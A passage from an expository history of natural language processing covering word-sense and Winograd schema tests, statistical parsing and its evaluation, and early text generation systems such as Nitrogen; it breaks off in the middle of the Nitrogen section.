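Size alone does not explain why the older networks outperform some language models. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scored 58.8 percent, below the most-frequent-sense baseline. In a study that Philippov and colleagues cite, GPT-4o, a much larger model from the same year, scored 82.5 percent on a sample of 400 items, compared with 91.25 percent for a human expert.

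Disagreement among people limits how much higher any score can go. On the 363 disputed items, all three lexicographers chose the same WordNet sense only 35.5 percent of the time. When Philippov and colleagues merged closely related senses, agreement rose to 63.1 percent. They then compared the best models with the lexicographers on 307 of these items, using a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement by chance. With WordNet's senses, the lexicographers agreed with one another slightly more (0.60) than with the models (0.55). With the merged senses, there was no reliable difference (0.81 for both). Over the whole test, the three leading models chose the right merged sense nearly 99 percent of the time.

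These scores come from a multiple-choice test in which the model sees the dictionary's list of senses, with the most frequent first. This order could hint at the answer, so Philippov and colleagues shuffled the lists. Always choosing the first sense was correct only 25.2 percent of the time on the shuffled lists, but the five strong models they tested lost just 0.2 points on average.

The same study gives a modern answer to Weaver's question about N. Adding five sentences before and one after the sentence in question raised accuracy by less than one point for two versions of the open-weights model Gemma 4. A single sentence usually contains enough context for a system that has already learned a great deal from other text, and Kaplan had found much the same with people.

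### Winograd schemas

Word-sense tests mix cases that require knowledge of the world with many that can be solved from familiar word combinations alone. Winograd schemas are meant to isolate the first kind. Each schema is a pair of sentences that differ in a word or two, which changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" refers to the trophy. With "small" in place of "big", "it" refers to the suitcase.

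Terry Winograd, who built SHRDLU, published the original example in 1972. In it, councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence or, in the other version, because "they" advocated it. In 2011 Hector Levesque proposed a collection of such pairs as a test of machine intelligence, and he developed it with Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern. The answers had to be obvious to people, but grammar and simple word statistics were not supposed to help find them. Because the answer changes between the two versions, a program that always chooses the councilmen gets exactly half the answers right, which is no better than guessing.

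At the first Winograd Schema Challenge competition, in 2016, the best program answered 58 percent of 60 pronoun questions correctly. People scored about 90 percent, and random guessing would have scored about 45 percent, since some questions had more than two possible answers. No program did well enough to reach the second round, which was to use actual Winograd schemas.

The method that succeeded contained no explicit reasoning about trophies. In 2018 Trieu Trinh and Quoc Le at Google replaced the pronoun with each candidate in turn and asked a language model which sentence was more probable:

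```
The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because the trophy is too big.
The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because the suitcase is too big.
```

In 2018, a combination of language models scored 63.7 percent on a standard set of 273 Winograd schema questions. The following year, RoBERTa reached 90.1 percent after training on tens of thousands of similar problems. In 2020, GPT-3 scored between 88 and 90 percent without special training on schemas.

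Many researchers doubted that these scores demonstrated common sense. Some schemas had shortcuts that their designers had missed. In one, a tree falls through a roof and the owner must get "it" removed or repaired. People often write about removing trees and repairing roofs, so a model can get both answers from word associations alone. Paul Trichelair and colleagues found 37 questions of this sort among the 273. They also swapped the two candidates in 131 of the sentences, which should have reversed the answers, but the early language models often gave the same answers as before.

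The Winograd schemas were also on the internet. OpenAI found 132 of them in GPT-3's training text, though the model's score was only 2.6 percent lower on the schemas without overlap. WinoGrande, a newer set of about 44,000 problems, was a stricter test because many statistical shortcuts had been filtered out. The best model in 2019 scored 79 percent on it, compared with 94 percent for people.

In 2021 Yanai Elazar and colleagues gave a model credit only when it solved both sentences of a pair. Scored this way, popular models without special training did no better than chance, so Elazar's group attributed most of the progress to training on similar problems. Davis and Morgenstern later said, with other researchers, that the challenge had been defeated but that the winning programs did not have common sense.

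These criticisms apply most strongly to models from 2018 to 2021. In 2023, GPT-4 scored 87.5 percent on WinoGrande after seeing five examples. But a model may still answer a published question correctly through association or memory, so a direct test of Bar-Hillel's famous sentence also requires some caution.

### Bar-Hillel's examples on translation programs

In *You, human*, Farrell (2024) had three systems translate the story about Little John into Italian. Google Translate and DeepL translated "pen" as *recinto*, an enclosure such as a sheep pen, and GPT-4 as *penna*, the writing tool.

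Farrell, a professional translator, does not think the two successes refute Bar-Hillel. He points out that the story is ambiguous even for people, because John might live on a farm and find his box among the sheep. But a sheep pen is still an enclosure, and Bar-Hillel asked whether a program could rule out the writing tool. By that standard, two ordinary translation services passed in 2024. One sentence is weak evidence either way, especially one that writers on translation have quoted since 1960. The inkstand sentences would be a better test, because a program would have to give different answers for the same words.

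He and colleagues built a large test of this kind for Chinese-to-English translation. Linguists wrote 600 pairs of Chinese sentences around ambiguous words and structures. For example, *gongguan* can mean attacking an enemy's building or researching a technical problem. Each sentence came with a right translation and a wrong one, and the test recorded which one a translation program assigned the higher probability.

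A transformer trained on nine million pairs of translated sentences chose the right translation 60.1 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. The test sentences came in pairs that needed different readings, but in 69 percent of these pairs the transformer chose the same reading for both sentences and so got one wrong. These figures imply that it got both sentences right in only about 26 percent of pairs (0.601 − 0.69/2), practically the same as the 25 percent expected from guessing.

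He and colleagues also gave the English translations, without the Chinese, to models trained on large amounts of ordinary text. The best of these, a version of BERT, picked the sensible translation 71.2 percent of the time. The figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggested that ordinary text contained useful knowledge that collections of translations did not provide. *Revisiting Commonsense Reasoning in Machine Translation*, by Liu, Wang and colleagues, confirmed that translation systems improve when they start from a model trained this way. In one example, a standard system wrote that students had to "recite school bags", while the improved one wrote that they had to carry them.

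The next generation of systems still had trouble with uncommon meanings. *DiBiMT* (Martelli, Perrella and colleagues, 2025) tested translation from English into eight languages with sentences such as "He poured a shot of whiskey", where a system might wrongly use the word for a gunshot or an injection. Only about 11 percent of the test cases used a word's most frequent sense. GPT-4, as of November 2023, was right 71 percent of the time, DeepL 66 percent and Google Translate 57 percent. These figures exclude translations that were on neither the list of good answers nor the list of bad ones, including a quarter of GPT-4's. Accuracy was lower for rarer senses.

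Specialist vocabulary causes a related problem. Bar-Hillel warned that if a glossary for chemistry gives a Russian word the one translation it almost always has in that field, an editor is unlikely to notice the exception. Man, Chen and colleagues report in *DMDTEval* that large language models still translate less well when they work across fields in which words change meaning.

### Which premise failed

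Language models later overturned Bar-Hillel's claim that a program could have the necessary knowledge only if someone supplied a universal encyclopedia. By learning to predict ordinary text, they picked up enough about the things it describes to choose the right sense of a word in most cases, without being given a table of the sizes of boxes and pens. Bar-Hillel had considered only knowledge that people put into the machine, an approach that worked poorly in Cyc.

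Weaver was right that the words around an ambiguous word are usually enough to settle its meaning, but only for a reader who already knows a good deal. Little John's story does not give the size of a playpen, and a program that had only the story could not work it out. Modern models interpret the same few words using knowledge drawn from millions of other texts.

The premise about inference is harder to judge. Farrell thinks it still holds and that no language model will ever be large enough, because people work out facts that they have not stored. His main example is *Brian di Nazareth*, the Italian title of *Monty Python's Life of Brian*. GPT-4 repeatedly failed to give the English title when it translated a sentence about the film. But human translators also have to know the title or look it up, so the example shows a gap in the model's knowledge and is little evidence about its ability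 to reason.

The disputes over Winograd schemas show that correct choices alone cannot establish whether a model reasons about sizes or relies on subtler associations. Centrone, Perini Brogi and Reifberger (2024), in *Machine Translation*, take a similar position on the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who held that people grasp a situation as a whole in a way that programs could not copy. They think the success of language models casts doubt on this view, at least if behaviour is the only criterion. Behaviour is the right criterion for Bar-Hillel's claim, because he said that no program would choose the correct meaning, whatever its method.

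## Rare events and statistical parsing

Language models choose between meanings by probability, and from about 1990 statistical parsers chose between trees in the same way. For decades before that, many linguists considered probabilities irrelevant to grammar, partly because of an argument that Noam Chomsky made in 1957. Chomsky compared two strings of words:

1. Colourless green ideas sleep furiously.
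2. Furiously sleep ideas green colourless.

"Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is nonsense but grammatical, while "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless" is a jumble. Chomsky assumed that neither string, nor any part of either, had ever occurred in English. He concluded that any statistical model would reject both "on identical grounds as equally 'remote' from English", although speakers easily tell them apart.

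In *Formal grammar and information theory*, Pereira (2000) pointed out that Chomsky's argument relies on an unstated assumption that a model must give zero probability to anything it has not seen. This is true if the model estimates an event's probability only by dividing its count by the total. But a model can also reserve some probability for unseen events, which is called smoothing. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed one smoothing method, which was published in 1953, four years before Chomsky's argument.

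Pereira then calculated the two probabilities with a simple model. It predicts each word from the one before it by way of 16 hidden classes:

```
P(next word | previous word) = sum over classes c of
                               P(c | previous word) × P(next word | c)
```

In this model, the previous word makes some word classes more likely, and each class makes some next words more likely. A program finds the classes itself by adjusting the probabilities until they fit the training text, in this case newspapers. Words that occur in similar surroundings end up with similar class probabilities. The model can therefore give "green ideas" a reasonable probability even if the phrase never appeared in the training text, because similar words appeared there in that order. It also needs far fewer probabilities. For a vocabulary of 10,000 words, 16 classes require about 320,000, while a separate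 probability for every pair of words would require 100 million.

According to this model, Chomsky's first string is about 200,000 times as probable as the second. This is enough to refute a claim about every statistical model, but it does not make probability a measure of grammaticality. A long grammatical sentence with rare words can easily be less probable than a short ungrammatical string of common ones. Researchers still dispute whether a theory of grammar could be based on the probabilities of strings. Lau, Clark and Lappin argued in 2017 that it could, and Sprouse, Yankama and colleagues replied in *Colorless green ideas do sleep furiously*.

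A parser can work without a full theory of grammar, because it only has to compare analyses of the same sentence. However, it needs sensible estimates for the many events that are missing from its training text.

### Zipf's law and sparse data

Under Zipf's law, a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so a few words account for much of any text and most of the vocabulary is rare. Bikel's *A Distributional Analysis of a Lexicalized Statistical Parsing Model* reports that the newspaper text most English parsers learned from contains 39,832 sentences and 950,028 words, 44,113 of them distinct. Only 10,437 of these distinct words occur six times or more, so 76 percent of the vocabulary occurs five times or fewer. For a text and vocabulary of this size, Zipf's law predicts that about 14,000 words would occur at least six times, so the real frequencies are somewhat more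 uneven than the law suggests.

Data is sparse when most of the events a model must handle occur rarely or never in its training text. The problem is much worse for combinations of words than for single words. The 44,113 distinct words can form almost two billion ordered pairs, but a text of 950,028 words contains fewer than a million adjacent pairs, many of them repeats. In Collins and Brooks's attachment test, nearly all the four-word combinations were absent from the training data. A larger text helps, but it also brings in new words, most of them rare.

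### The Penn Treebank and bracketing F1

The Penn Treebank of 1993 contained more than 4.5 million words of American English, and its most widely used part was about a million words from the *Wall Street Journal*. Its parse trees labeled every phrase, so researchers could use a program to extract grammar rules from them instead of writing the rules themselves. They also agreed on which sections to use for training and which for testing, so they could compare parsers directly.

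The usual measure for comparing them was bracketing F1. A phrase in the parser's tree is correct if the treebank has a phrase with the same label, the same first word and the same last word. Precision is the share of the parser's phrases that are correct, and recall is the share of the treebank's phrases that the parser found. F1 combines the two:

```
F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
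```

A parser cannot get a high F1 by proposing only the few phrases it is sure of, because its recall would be low.

Suppose the treebank attaches "with the telescope" to "saw", and a parser attaches it to "the man":

```
Treebank: [S [NP I] [VP saw [NP the man] [PP with [NP the telescope]]]]
Parser:   [S [NP I] [VP saw [NP [NP the man] [PP with [NP the telescope]]]]]
```

The treebank's tree has six phrases and the parser found all of them, so recall is 100 percent. The parser also proposed a seventh phrase, "the man with the telescope", because it attached the prepositional phrase (PP) "with the telescope" to "the man". Precision is therefore 6/7, or 85.7 percent. The F1 is 92.3, even though this mistake changes who has the telescope.

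Real scores average over thousands of phrases, many of which are as easy as "the man". The treebank also made parsing look easier because its trees left out some levels of structure, which gave parsers fewer phrases to get wrong. Manning and Carpenter concluded in 1997 that these flat trees made the treebank a fairly weak test.

### A grammar with probabilities

A probabilistic context-free grammar gives every rule a probability, and the probabilities of all the rules for one category add up to 1. The simplest way to estimate them is to count how often each rule occurs in a treebank and divide by the number of times its category occurs. An invented treebank of 100 short sentences might give these figures, where Det is a determiner such as "the":

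| Rule | Count | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| VP → V NP | 60 of 100 | 0.60 |
| VP → V NP PP | 20 of 100 | 0.20 |
| VP → V | 20 of 100 | 0.20 |
| NP → Det N | 200 of 400 | 0.50 |
| NP → NP PP | 100 of 400 | 0.25 |
| NP → pronoun | 100 of 400 | 0.25 |

In this treebank, every sentence consists of a noun phrase and a verb phrase, and every prepositional phrase consists of a preposition and a noun phrase, so those two rules have a probability of 1. The probability of a tree is the product of the probabilities of its rules. For the two readings of "saw the man with the telescope", the calculation is:

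```
attached to "saw":  0.20 × 0.50 × 0.50 × w         = 0.0500 × w
attached to "man":  0.60 × 0.25 × 0.50 × 0.50 × w  = 0.0375 × w
```

The two factors of 0.50 are for "the man" and "the telescope". The factor *w* combines the probabilities of the individual words, such as the probability that a noun is "telescope". Both trees contain the same words with the same parts of speech, so *w* is the same in both. Under this grammar, the first reading is more probable than the second by a ratio of four to three.

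In "saw the man with the beard", *w* is different but the ratio is still four to three, so the grammar attaches the beard to the seeing. It makes the same mistake in "saw the roof of the house". The grammar chooses each rule independently and from the category alone, so it chooses between VP → V NP and VP → V NP PP without any information about the verb, the noun or even the preposition. Different counts could reverse the preference, but they would reverse it for every such sentence. On the newspaper attachments that Ratnaparkhi and colleagues collected, a grammar like this could at best match the 59 percent accuracy of always choosing the noun.

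The independence assumption causes other errors too. The invented grammar gives every noun phrase a one-in-four chance of being a pronoun, whether it is a subject or an object, although pronouns are much more common as subjects.

But independence also makes the search fast. Since the inside of a phrase has no effect on the rules outside it, a chart parser only needs to keep the most probable analysis of each category for each stretch of words. It can find the best of millions of trees without listing them. A grammar read directly off the Penn Treebank had an F1 of about 72 or 73 on newspaper text, so later researchers tried to weaken the independence assumption without making the search impossible.

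### Conditioning on head words

One remedy was to include words in the rules. Every phrase has a head, the word that largely determines how the phrase behaves, such as the verb of a verb phrase or the preposition of a prepositional phrase. A lexicalised grammar adds the head to each label:

```
VP[saw] → V[saw] NP[man] PP[with]
```

The grammar can now have different probabilities for "saw" and "put", or for "with" and "of".

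David Magerman's SPATTER (1995) was an early parser of this kind. It made each choice using decision trees, sequences of learned questions about the nearby words and labels, and scored above 84. In 1996 Collins, in *A New Statistical Parser Based on Bigram Lexical Dependencies*, described a much simpler parser based on the probabilities of pairs of head words. The parser did at least as well as SPATTER and could learn from 40,000 sentences in under 15 minutes. Collins's later parsers scored about 88, and one by Eugene Charniak scored 89.7.

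Adding words to the rules makes the sparse data problem far worse, because a treebank is unlikely to contain any particular combination of words, such as "saw", "man" and "with". *Intricacies of Collins' Parsing Model* (Bikel, 2004) explains how the later parsers avoided counting whole rules. They built each phrase in small steps, starting with its head and working outwards. For this verb phrase, the parser would start with "saw", add a noun phrase, choose "man" as its head, add a prepositional phrase and choose "with" as its head. The probability of each step depended on the head of the larger phrase and on a few other facts, such as which objects the verb still needed.

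Even these small steps required smoothing. To estimate how likely "with" was at a given step, the parser combined three estimates:

- *e*₁ used the head word "saw" and the surrounding structure.
- *e*₂ replaced "saw" with its part of speech.
- *e*₃ used only the fact that the new word was a preposition.

```
P = λ₁e₁ + (1 − λ₁)[λ₂e₂ + (1 − λ₂)e₃]
λ = c / (c + 5u)
```

Here *c* is the number of times the context occurred in training, and *u* is the number of different words the parser saw in it. If a context occurred ten times with eight different words, its weight λ is 10/50, or 0.2. If it occurred ten times with two different words, the weight rises to 0.5, because the context seems to predict the word better. If it never occurred, the weight is zero and the parser relies on the less specific estimates. Collins and Brooks's attachment program had used only one level of evidence at a time.

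The scores also depended on many small engineering decisions. When Bikel rebuilt one of Collins's parsers from the published descriptions alone, his version made 11 percent more errors than the original.

### What the word pairs contributed

Researchers widely believed that much of the improvement came from pairs of head words, which seemed to substitute for knowledge of meaning. Gildea (2001), in *Corpus Variation and Parser Performance*, tested this by removing all such pairs from an approximate copy of one of Collins's parsers, and F1 fell by less than half a point. Bikel repeated the experiment with a closer copy of a later version, and the score fell from 90.0 to 89.7.

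Bikel also counted how often the parser could use the pairs. While parsing 1,917 sentences, it asked for the probability of a new head word 219 million times. The table shows the most specific evidence available:

| Evidence | Share of requests |
|---|---|
| The other head word and the structure | 1.5% |
| The other head's part of speech and the structure | 11.0% |
| The new word's part of speech only | 87.4% |

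Most of the requests behind these figures came from bad analyses that the parser later discarded, so the figures did not show that the pairs were too rare to matter. In a second paper from the same year, Bikel counted only the requests needed for the analysis that the parser finally chose, and word pairs were available for 28.8 percent of them.

The pairs made little difference even when they were available. Bikel measured their effect in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The median uncertainty about a new head word was about 3.8 bits, and knowing the other head word typically reduced it by only about 0.1 bits. Sparse data was therefore only part of the explanation.

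Word pairs can still be informative. Hindle and Rooth had learned useful preferences from them using 13 million words of news, far more text than the treebank contained. The design of Collins's parser also limited what the pairs could do. The head of "with the telescope" is "with", so the parser used the pairs "saw"/"with" and "with"/"telescope", but never "saw"/"telescope". The probability of "telescope" after "with" is the same in both readings, so it cancels out, just as *w* did in the simpler grammar. The parser could learn that "with" often follows a particular verb, but replacing "telescope" with "beard" would not change its choice.

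Individual head words were more useful for predicting structure. Bikel removed them from the choice of which phrases to add, so the parser no longer distinguished verbs that usually take an object from verbs that do not. The score fell from 89.7 to 88.5, about four times the drop from removing the pairs. The most useful information the parser learned about a word was therefore the kind in Gross's tables, stored as probabilities instead of pluses and minuses.

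### Finer categories

Another remedy was to divide the treebank's categories into smaller ones. In 1998 Mark Johnson added to each category the label of the phrase directly containing it. A noun phrase directly under a sentence, usually the subject, then had different probabilities from one under a verb phrase. This simple change raised the F1 of a treebank grammar from about 72 to about 80.

In *Accurate Unlexicalized Parsing* (2003), Klein and Manning added more distinctions of this kind by hand and reached 86.4 without head words, better than the early lexicalised parsers and only a few points below the best ones. Much of the basic grammar's weakness had therefore come from overly broad categories, and could be fixed without knowledge about particular pairs of words.

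Slav Petrov and colleagues automated the process in 2006. Their program split every category in two, adjusted the probabilities to fit the treebank, undid the splits that helped least, and repeated these steps several times. Some of the resulting categories were easy to interpret. One type of proper noun was mostly names of months, and another was mostly first names. Like the classes in Pereira's model, these categories let the program apply what it had learned about common words to similar but rarer ones. A version from 2007 scored above 90.

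| Parser | Year | Main idea | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic treebank grammar | 1990s | Count the rules | about 72 |
| Magerman's SPATTER | 1995 | Decision trees with words | above 84 |
| Collins's later parsers | 1997–1999 | Head words and small steps | about 88 |
| Charniak's parser | 2000 | Head words and more context | 89.7 |
| Klein and Manning | 2003 | Categories split by hand | 86.4 |
| Petrov and Klein | 2007 | Categories split automatically | above 90 |

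Small differences in this table mean little, because some of the scores exclude very long sentences. Neural parsers have since passed all of them.

### Scores outside newspaper text

In 2007 many parsed sentences still contained a serious error, although scores above 90 could suggest that parsing was nearly solved. Bikel's copy of Collins's parser scored 90.0 on sentences of up to 40 words, but in 31 percent of them at least one of its phrases overlapped a correct phrase without either containing the other. The test sentences also came from the same newspaper as the training sentences.

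In *Reranking and Self-Training for Parser Adaptation* (2006), McClosky, Charniak and Johnson tested Charniak's parser on English from outside the *Wall Street Journal*. It scored 89.7 on the *Journal* itself, 82.9 on the Brown corpus, whose annotated sections were mostly fiction and popular writing, and only 74.0 on telephone conversations.

Some of this drop would have occurred with any training text, because other kinds of text can be harder to parse. Gildea had trained a parser on newspaper text, and its F1 fell from 86.4 on newspaper text to 80.6 on the Brown corpus. When he trained it on the Brown corpus instead, it scored 84.0 there. Training on matching text therefore recovered 3.4 of the 5.8 points, though the comparison is rough because the Brown treebank was less than half the size of the newspaper one.

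Annotating a new treebank for every kind of text would have been very expensive, so McClosky and colleagues tried two cheaper methods. The first was a reranker, a second program that used more detailed clues to choose among the parser's 50 best analyses. It raised the score on the Brown corpus from 82.9 to 85.2. For the second method, self-training, they had the system parse 2.5 million sentences from the *Los Angeles Times*, then trained the parser on that output and the original treebank. With both methods, the score rose to 87.8, close to the 88.4 of a system trained on the Brown treebank.

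The parser learned from its own guesses, some of which were wrong, and the new sentences also came from news articles, which were not especially similar to fiction. McClosky and colleagues suggested that the additional text still helped because it filled gaps in the newspaper data. A parser can often analyse a sentence correctly from its general pattern and so collect evidence about the rare words in it. Unannotated text was therefore a partial remedy for sparse data. It helped much less with telephone conversations, where the two methods together raised the score only from 74.0 to 77.0.

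### Long-distance dependencies

Even on newspaper text, a parser with a good average score could fail almost completely on particular constructions. In "What do frogs eat?", "what" is the object of "eat", although the two words are at opposite ends of the sentence. In "the paper which I wrote", "paper" is the object of "wrote". Linguists call these relations unbounded dependencies because any number of clauses can come between the two words, as in "the paper which she said he thought I wrote".

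In *Unbounded Dependency Recovery for Parser Evaluation*, Rimell, Clark and Steedman (2009) collected 80 test sentences for each of seven such constructions and checked whether five parsers connected the right words in the right grammatical relation. Overall, the parsers recovered between 25 and 59 percent of the dependencies. The table shows how widely the results varied and how often each construction occurs in the Penn Treebank.

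| Example | Share of sentences | Worst and best parser |
|---|---|---|
| the instrument that measures depth | 7.4% | 54–82% |
| the paper I wrote | 2.8% | 1–66% |
| the paper which I wrote | 1.4% | 17–59% |
| I heard what she said | 1.3% | 18–76% |
| Mary saw and Susan bought the book | 1.2% | 35–49% |
| the responsibility which the government said lay with the voters | 0.4% | 6–33% |
| What did you eat? | not counted | 28–41% |

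Two of the parsers, C&C and Enju, used richer grammars that represented these dependencies directly, and they did best overall. The widely used Stanford parser recovered only 1 percent of the dependencies in phrases like "the paper I wrote", where no word such as "which" marks the start of the clause. Like most parsers trained on the treebank, it was not designed to recover such relations. None of the five parsers identified "documents" as the object of "trust" in "a sheaf of documents both sides can trust".

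Errors like these had almost no effect on the usual scores. Rimell and colleagues estimated that unbounded dependencies would always be a fraction of a percent of all the dependencies in a text, yet more than 10 percent of the treebank's sentences contained at least one of the types they tested. In some applications, getting these dependencies right could determine whether the output was useful at all. A question-answering program that confuses the subject and object of "What do frogs eat?" may look for what eats frogs and answer "Herons".

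Rarity in the training text caused many of the failures. Questions are uncommon in the *Wall Street Journal*, and C&C recovered only 27.5 percent of the dependencies in object questions, compared with 81.2 percent when it used a model trained on additional questions. In "shadows that they imagined were Apaches", C&C failed because "imagined" never appeared in the training data with the grammatical category it needed there. Other errors were ordinary attachment mistakes, such as connecting "which he poured" to a spring instead of to the buckets of water that came from it.

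The overall figures may exaggerate how badly the parsers did on ordinary text, because the test gave rare constructions as much weight as common ones. In *Evaluation of Dependency Parsers on Unbounded Dependencies*, Nivre, Rimell and colleagues (2010) recalculated the results for the six constructions other than questions, weighting each by its frequency in the treebank. By this measure, the best parser, Enju, recovered 71 percent of the long-distance dependencies. Nivre and colleagues also tested two dependency parsers that attached about 90 percent of all words correctly on standard tests. With extra training on questions and rules for inferring the missing links, these parsers recovered about half of the long-distance dependencies, or 63 and 67 percent of them when weighted by frequency.

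## Generating text

A generator starts with a table of data or some other record of facts and has to choose which facts to mention, in what order and in which words, whereas a parser starts with words that a person has already chosen. Structural ambiguity matters less than in parsing because the program starts from a single intended meaning, though it can still produce a sentence that readers misinterpret. Irregularity matters more, because one odd choice of words is enough to make a text sound foreign.

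English speakers call tea "strong" and a computer "powerful", although the adjectives are close in meaning. A parser can accept "powerful tea" without harm, since the phrase is rare. A generator with only a general rule for putting adjectives before nouns will produce "powerful tea" as readily as "strong tea", and any fluent reader will notice the error. Linguists call such preferred combinations collocations, a kind of multiword expression. The linguist Igor Mel'čuk devised lexical functions to record them. One function, Magn, gives the usual word for intensifying another: "strong" for tea, "heavy" for rain, "deep" for sleep. Someone has to enter these values word by word, much as Gross's team did for French verbs.

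Even a short text requires many such choices. If a program made each one idiomatically 98 percent of the time, and its mistakes were independent, only about 36 percent of texts with 50 choices would have no mistakes (0.98⁵⁰).

### From a weather record to a sentence

In a 2000 textbook, Ehud Reiter and Robert Dale divided generation into six tasks, summarised in van Miltenburg and Lin's *Natural Language Generation* (2025). The tasks are choosing what to communicate, putting it in order, choosing words and constructions, choosing how to refer to people and things, grouping the facts into sentences, and converting the result into text. Researchers usually arrange these tasks in three stages: content selection, sentence planning and realisation. Gatt and Krahmer's *Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation* (2017) notes that earlier surveys treated some version of this pipeline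 as the field's consensus design.

Here is an invented weather record for one afternoon and evening:

```
time     wind direction   speed (knots)   rain (mm)
12:00    south-west       10              0
18:00    south-west       11              0
24:00    west             20              0
```

Content selection picks the facts worth reporting. A program for sailors might leave out the rain, and also the rise from 10 to 11 knots, which is too small to matter. A program for farmers might report only that it will stay dry. The sailors' version keeps two facts:

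```
start:   south-west, 10 knots
change:  west, 20 knots, at 24:00
```

If the program gave each fact its own sentence, the forecast would read "The wind is south-westerly at 10 knots. The wind is westerly at 20 knots at 24:00." Sentence planning combines the two, a step called aggregation, and chooses the words. "Veer" is suitable because it means a clockwise change of wind direction, and "by midnight" sounds more natural than "at 24:00":

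```
subject:  the wind (south-westerly, 10 knots)
verbs:    veer (to the west), increase (to 20 knots)
tense:    future
time:     by midnight
```

Realisation puts these elements in order, adds the small grammatical words and gives every word its correct form: "The south-westerly wind of 10 knots will veer to the west and increase to 20 knots by midnight." In the present tense, the realiser would have to use "veers" and "increases". In *Building Natural Language Generation Systems* (1996), Reiter lists other tasks, such as writing "boxes" rather than "boxs" and leaving out the comma that would normally follow "my sister-in-law" when the phrase ends a sentence, as in "I saw Helen Jones, my sister-in-law."

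The rules of realisation are the same for texts about weather and medicine, so different projects can share a realiser. But content selection depends on the subject and the reader, so developers mostly had to program it again for each new application.

### Templates and realisers

Many programs skipped most of this work by using templates, which are strings with gaps for the data. A template for the weather record might be "Wind [direction] [speed], becoming [direction] [speed] by [time]." Reiter estimated in *NLG vs. Templates* (1995) that thousands or even millions of programs in everyday use produced text automatically, but that probably fewer than ten used the linguistic methods researchers had developed.

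A programmer can write a template in minutes without knowing any linguistics. The results are sometimes clumsy. Apple's Balloon Help, which explained items on a Macintosh screen, displayed "a(n) Microsoft Word document" because it could not choose between "a" and "an". But programmers can often avoid such problems by rewording the template. For example, "Number of iterations run: 1" avoids the error in "1 iterations were run".

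Templates become harder to manage as the number of situations grows. Reiter cites an organisation whose automatic letter system had grown to nearly 1,000 form letters. Its staff, who were under pressure to work quickly, mostly used 10 to 20 that were close enough. Changing the style of templates is also laborious. To move dates to the beginning of every sentence, a programmer may have to rewrite many templates, whereas one change to a grammar-based generator could be enough.

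Most of the work in using a grammar-based generator comes at the start, because it needs a grammar, a dictionary and an explicit representation of what each text should communicate. A scientific program that reports its number of iterations has no such representation of them, and few programmers would add one just to get a plural right. In 1995 few people could build these generators, and they had little software to reuse. The reusable realisers that did exist needed what Langkilde and Knight (1998), in *Generation that Exploits Corpus-Based Statistical Knowledge*, called "a daunting amount of linguistic detail" as input.

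Reiter knew of no grammar-based system that owed its success mainly to better grammar, though he might have been expected to favour such systems because he then worked for CoGenTex, which developed generation software. FoG, which wrote Canadian weather reports, was useful partly because it produced English and French versions with no delay for translation. PLANDOC, which summarised engineers' work, could put into one sentence information that would otherwise need six.

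According to *Document Automation Architectures and Technologies* (2021), Dale found in 2020 that most commercial products for turning data into text still used "smart templates". The linguistic knowledge built into them was generally limited to number agreement, as in "one stock" and "three stocks".

### The generation gap

Dividing generation into stages also created a problem that Marie Meteer called the generation gap. The planning stage chooses and organises facts without checking which words and constructions the language offers, so it can produce a plan that has no grammatical wording.

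*Abstract Linguistic Resources for Text Planning* (Meteer, 1990) shows how choosing one word can limit how a program expresses the rest of its meaning. If the program has already chosen the verb "decide" to describe an important decision, it cannot add the importance as an adverb, because English speakers do not say "decide importantly". It needs the noun to say "make an important decision". Similarly, a battalion with a defensive mission is "defending", but one with an offensive mission is not "offending", so the program has to switch to "attacking" or change the rest of the sentence.

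Most generators of the time avoided the gap by planning in units that could each become a whole clause. This was safe but made the text repetitive. Reiter gives the example "The house is white. The house is large. The house is owned by John." A person would write "John owns a large white house", which puts three facts in one clause. To do the same, a program has to know which facts can become adjectives, adverbs or nouns.

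Meteer's solution was a level of representation between the plan and the words. In her Spokesman system, the planner chose from categories such as "event" and "object", and each category allowed only certain additions. An event can have a manner, as in "quickly decided", and an object can have a property, as in "an important decision". To mention importance, the planner therefore had to present the decision as an object, and could not build "decide importantly". The method required someone to work out these categories for the whole language, which Meteer described as an ongoing task. Leo Wanner proposed a different link between plan and words in *Building Another Bridge over the Generation Gap* (1994), based on Mel'čuk's lexical functions.

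Rubinoff's *Integrating Text Planning and Linguistic Choice Without Abandoning Modularity* (2000) explains why neither the text planner nor the linguistic stage can make some choices alone. English allows both "John killed him with a gun" and "John shot him dead". The first is better if the text will go on to discuss the gun, and the second if it will discuss the death. Only the planner has information about what comes next, but only the linguistic stage has the information that English allows both forms for guns and not for viruses, since "John virused him sick" is impossible. In Rubinoff's IGEN system, the linguistic stage proposed several wordings and labelled each with its effects, such as what it emphasised or left out, and the planner used the labels to choose one.

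Reiter argued in 1994 that such interactions were minor enough to ignore or handle case by case, and developers often did so. Kathleen McKeown's TEXT system, which described ships and other military equipment, left out the fact that something travelled in water whenever stating it would require an adjective, because the only one available was the awkward "water-going". This worked because the fact never happened to be important in those sentences. Reiter's approach is sensible for a narrow domain, where developers can find the difficult cases by testing, but developers of a general-purpose generator would keep finding new ones.

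### Nitrogen

Irene Langkilde and Kevin Knight, at the University of Southern California, wanted a generator that needed much less detailed knowledge of English. Their program, Nitrogen, first used simple rules to produce an enormous number of candidate sentences, most of them bad. This overgeneration was deliberate, though it would be a defect in a parser's grammar. Nitrogen then chose one sentence using statistics about pairs of neighbouring words, collected from two years of the *Wall Street Journal*.

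For example, a rule for nouns ending in "-x" produced plurals in both "-xes" and "-xen", giving "boxes" and "oxen" but also "boxen" and "oxes". Langkilde and Knight did not need a list of exceptions, because the wrong forms never occurred in the newspaper and so received very low scores.

Nitrogen stored the candidates in a word lattice, a network in which every path from start to end is a sentence. Here is a small one for a meaning that involves dogs, eating and a bone:

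```
         ┌─ the ─────┐          ┌─ ate ──────┐   ┌─ the ─────┐
start ───┤           ├── dogs ──┼─ eat ──────┼───┼─ a ───────┼── bone ── end
         └─ nothing ─┘          └─ will eat ─┘   └─ nothing ─┘
```

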